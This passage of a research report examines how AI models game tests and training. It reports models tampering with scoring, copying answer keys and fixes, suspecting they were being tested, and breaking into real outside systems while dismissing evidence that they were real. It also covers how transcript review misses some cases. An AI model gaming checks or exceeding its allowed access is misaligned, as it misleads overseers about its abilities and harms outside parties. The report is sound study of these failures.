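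Opus 4.6 also sometimes suspected during training that it was being tested. Anthropic monitored patterns in the model's internal activity related to awareness of being tested, and found that one group of them was genuinely active in about 1 in 1,000 RL transcripts. In some of these, the model was stuck and had begun to think that the problem was impossible or the environment broken. For example, when asked to prove a false theorem, it wondered whether the real test was to notice the error. The model was also stuck before it searched for the BrowseComp answers, but the training examples don't show it searching for an answer key.

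### Mistaken beliefs about the test

A model that reasons about its situation can get it wrong, as Opus 4.6 did when it first guessed that it was being tested on GAIA. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. Because of this belief, the agents went on to target the scoring even though they could already produce the required answers, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems in the process.

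A developer's instructions can also mislead a model. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems they reached were real. One model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica.

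Anthropic then showed pieces of the evidence, without the earlier context, to other copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original was. The original had the information but interpreted it in a way that let it continue with its task.

### How often it happens, and where the habit comes from

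The cases differ most in how often the exploit occurred and in whether the model showed any sign of thinking about a test.

| Case | Setting | Within reach | How often | Reasoning about a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Training | Copies of the missing code | 12.3% of attempts in one run | None reported |
| SWE-bench | Test | The developers' later fix | No overall rate | Not evident from the commands |
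| Faster calculation, o3 (METR) | Test | The timing functions | 5 of 24 runs | None reported |
| Faster training script, o3 (the engineer's reproduction) | Test | The reference weights | 10 of 10 runs | Mentioned an "autograder environment" |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | Test | The published answer key | 2 of 1,266 questions | Identified the test by name |

These figures don't give a general rate for frontier models, because they depend on how easily the model could reach the answer and how hard the task was to do honestly. A low average can also include a task with frequent cheating. METR's overall figure for o3 was about 1%, but o3 tampered with the scoring in 21% of its runs on the calculation task. People also look hardest at tasks with suspicious scores, so the best-documented tasks probably have more cheating than typical ones.

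The counts miss some cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss the questions. It also had another model flag transcripts in which Opus 4.6 might have found an answer online, and people reviewed the flagged transcripts. An improved version of this check later found three more instances, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Reading transcripts works when the model has to open a file or visit a page, but it won't reveal an answer the model memorised from its training text.

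Transcripts can show that models look up answers, and roughly how often, but not which part of training caused this. One member of the SWE-bench team said the problem with later history seemed to affect only more recent models, and suggested that reward hacking during their later training might be the reason. That is plausible, given the training signal that copied code received in Zhang and colleagues' run. But recent models are also better at using Git and work on a problem for longer before giving up. Either improvement could lead a model to the fix even if training had never rewarded an exploit.

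The BrowseComp case has the same difficulty. To find the answer key, Opus 4.6 had to know the names of benchmarks, persist after hundreds of failures, and write a short program. It could have learned the names from ordinary text, and the persistence and programming from honest work on long tasks. Nothing in the account shows that training had ever rewarded it for finding an answer key.

Access to a model's training records doesn't always reveal where a behaviour came from. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning about simulations, and found no definitive root cause. Some RL transcripts contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common over training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly encouraging it. Adding more alignment training environments reduced it, though that doesn't explain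 how it began.

To find the cause of an answer-seeking habit, developers could train one copy of a model with the leaks open and another with them closed, as in the earlier experiments, then test both on new tasks where they could find a different kind of answer. If the copy trained with open leaks looked for those answers more often, the leaks would have taught it something that carried over to the new tasks.
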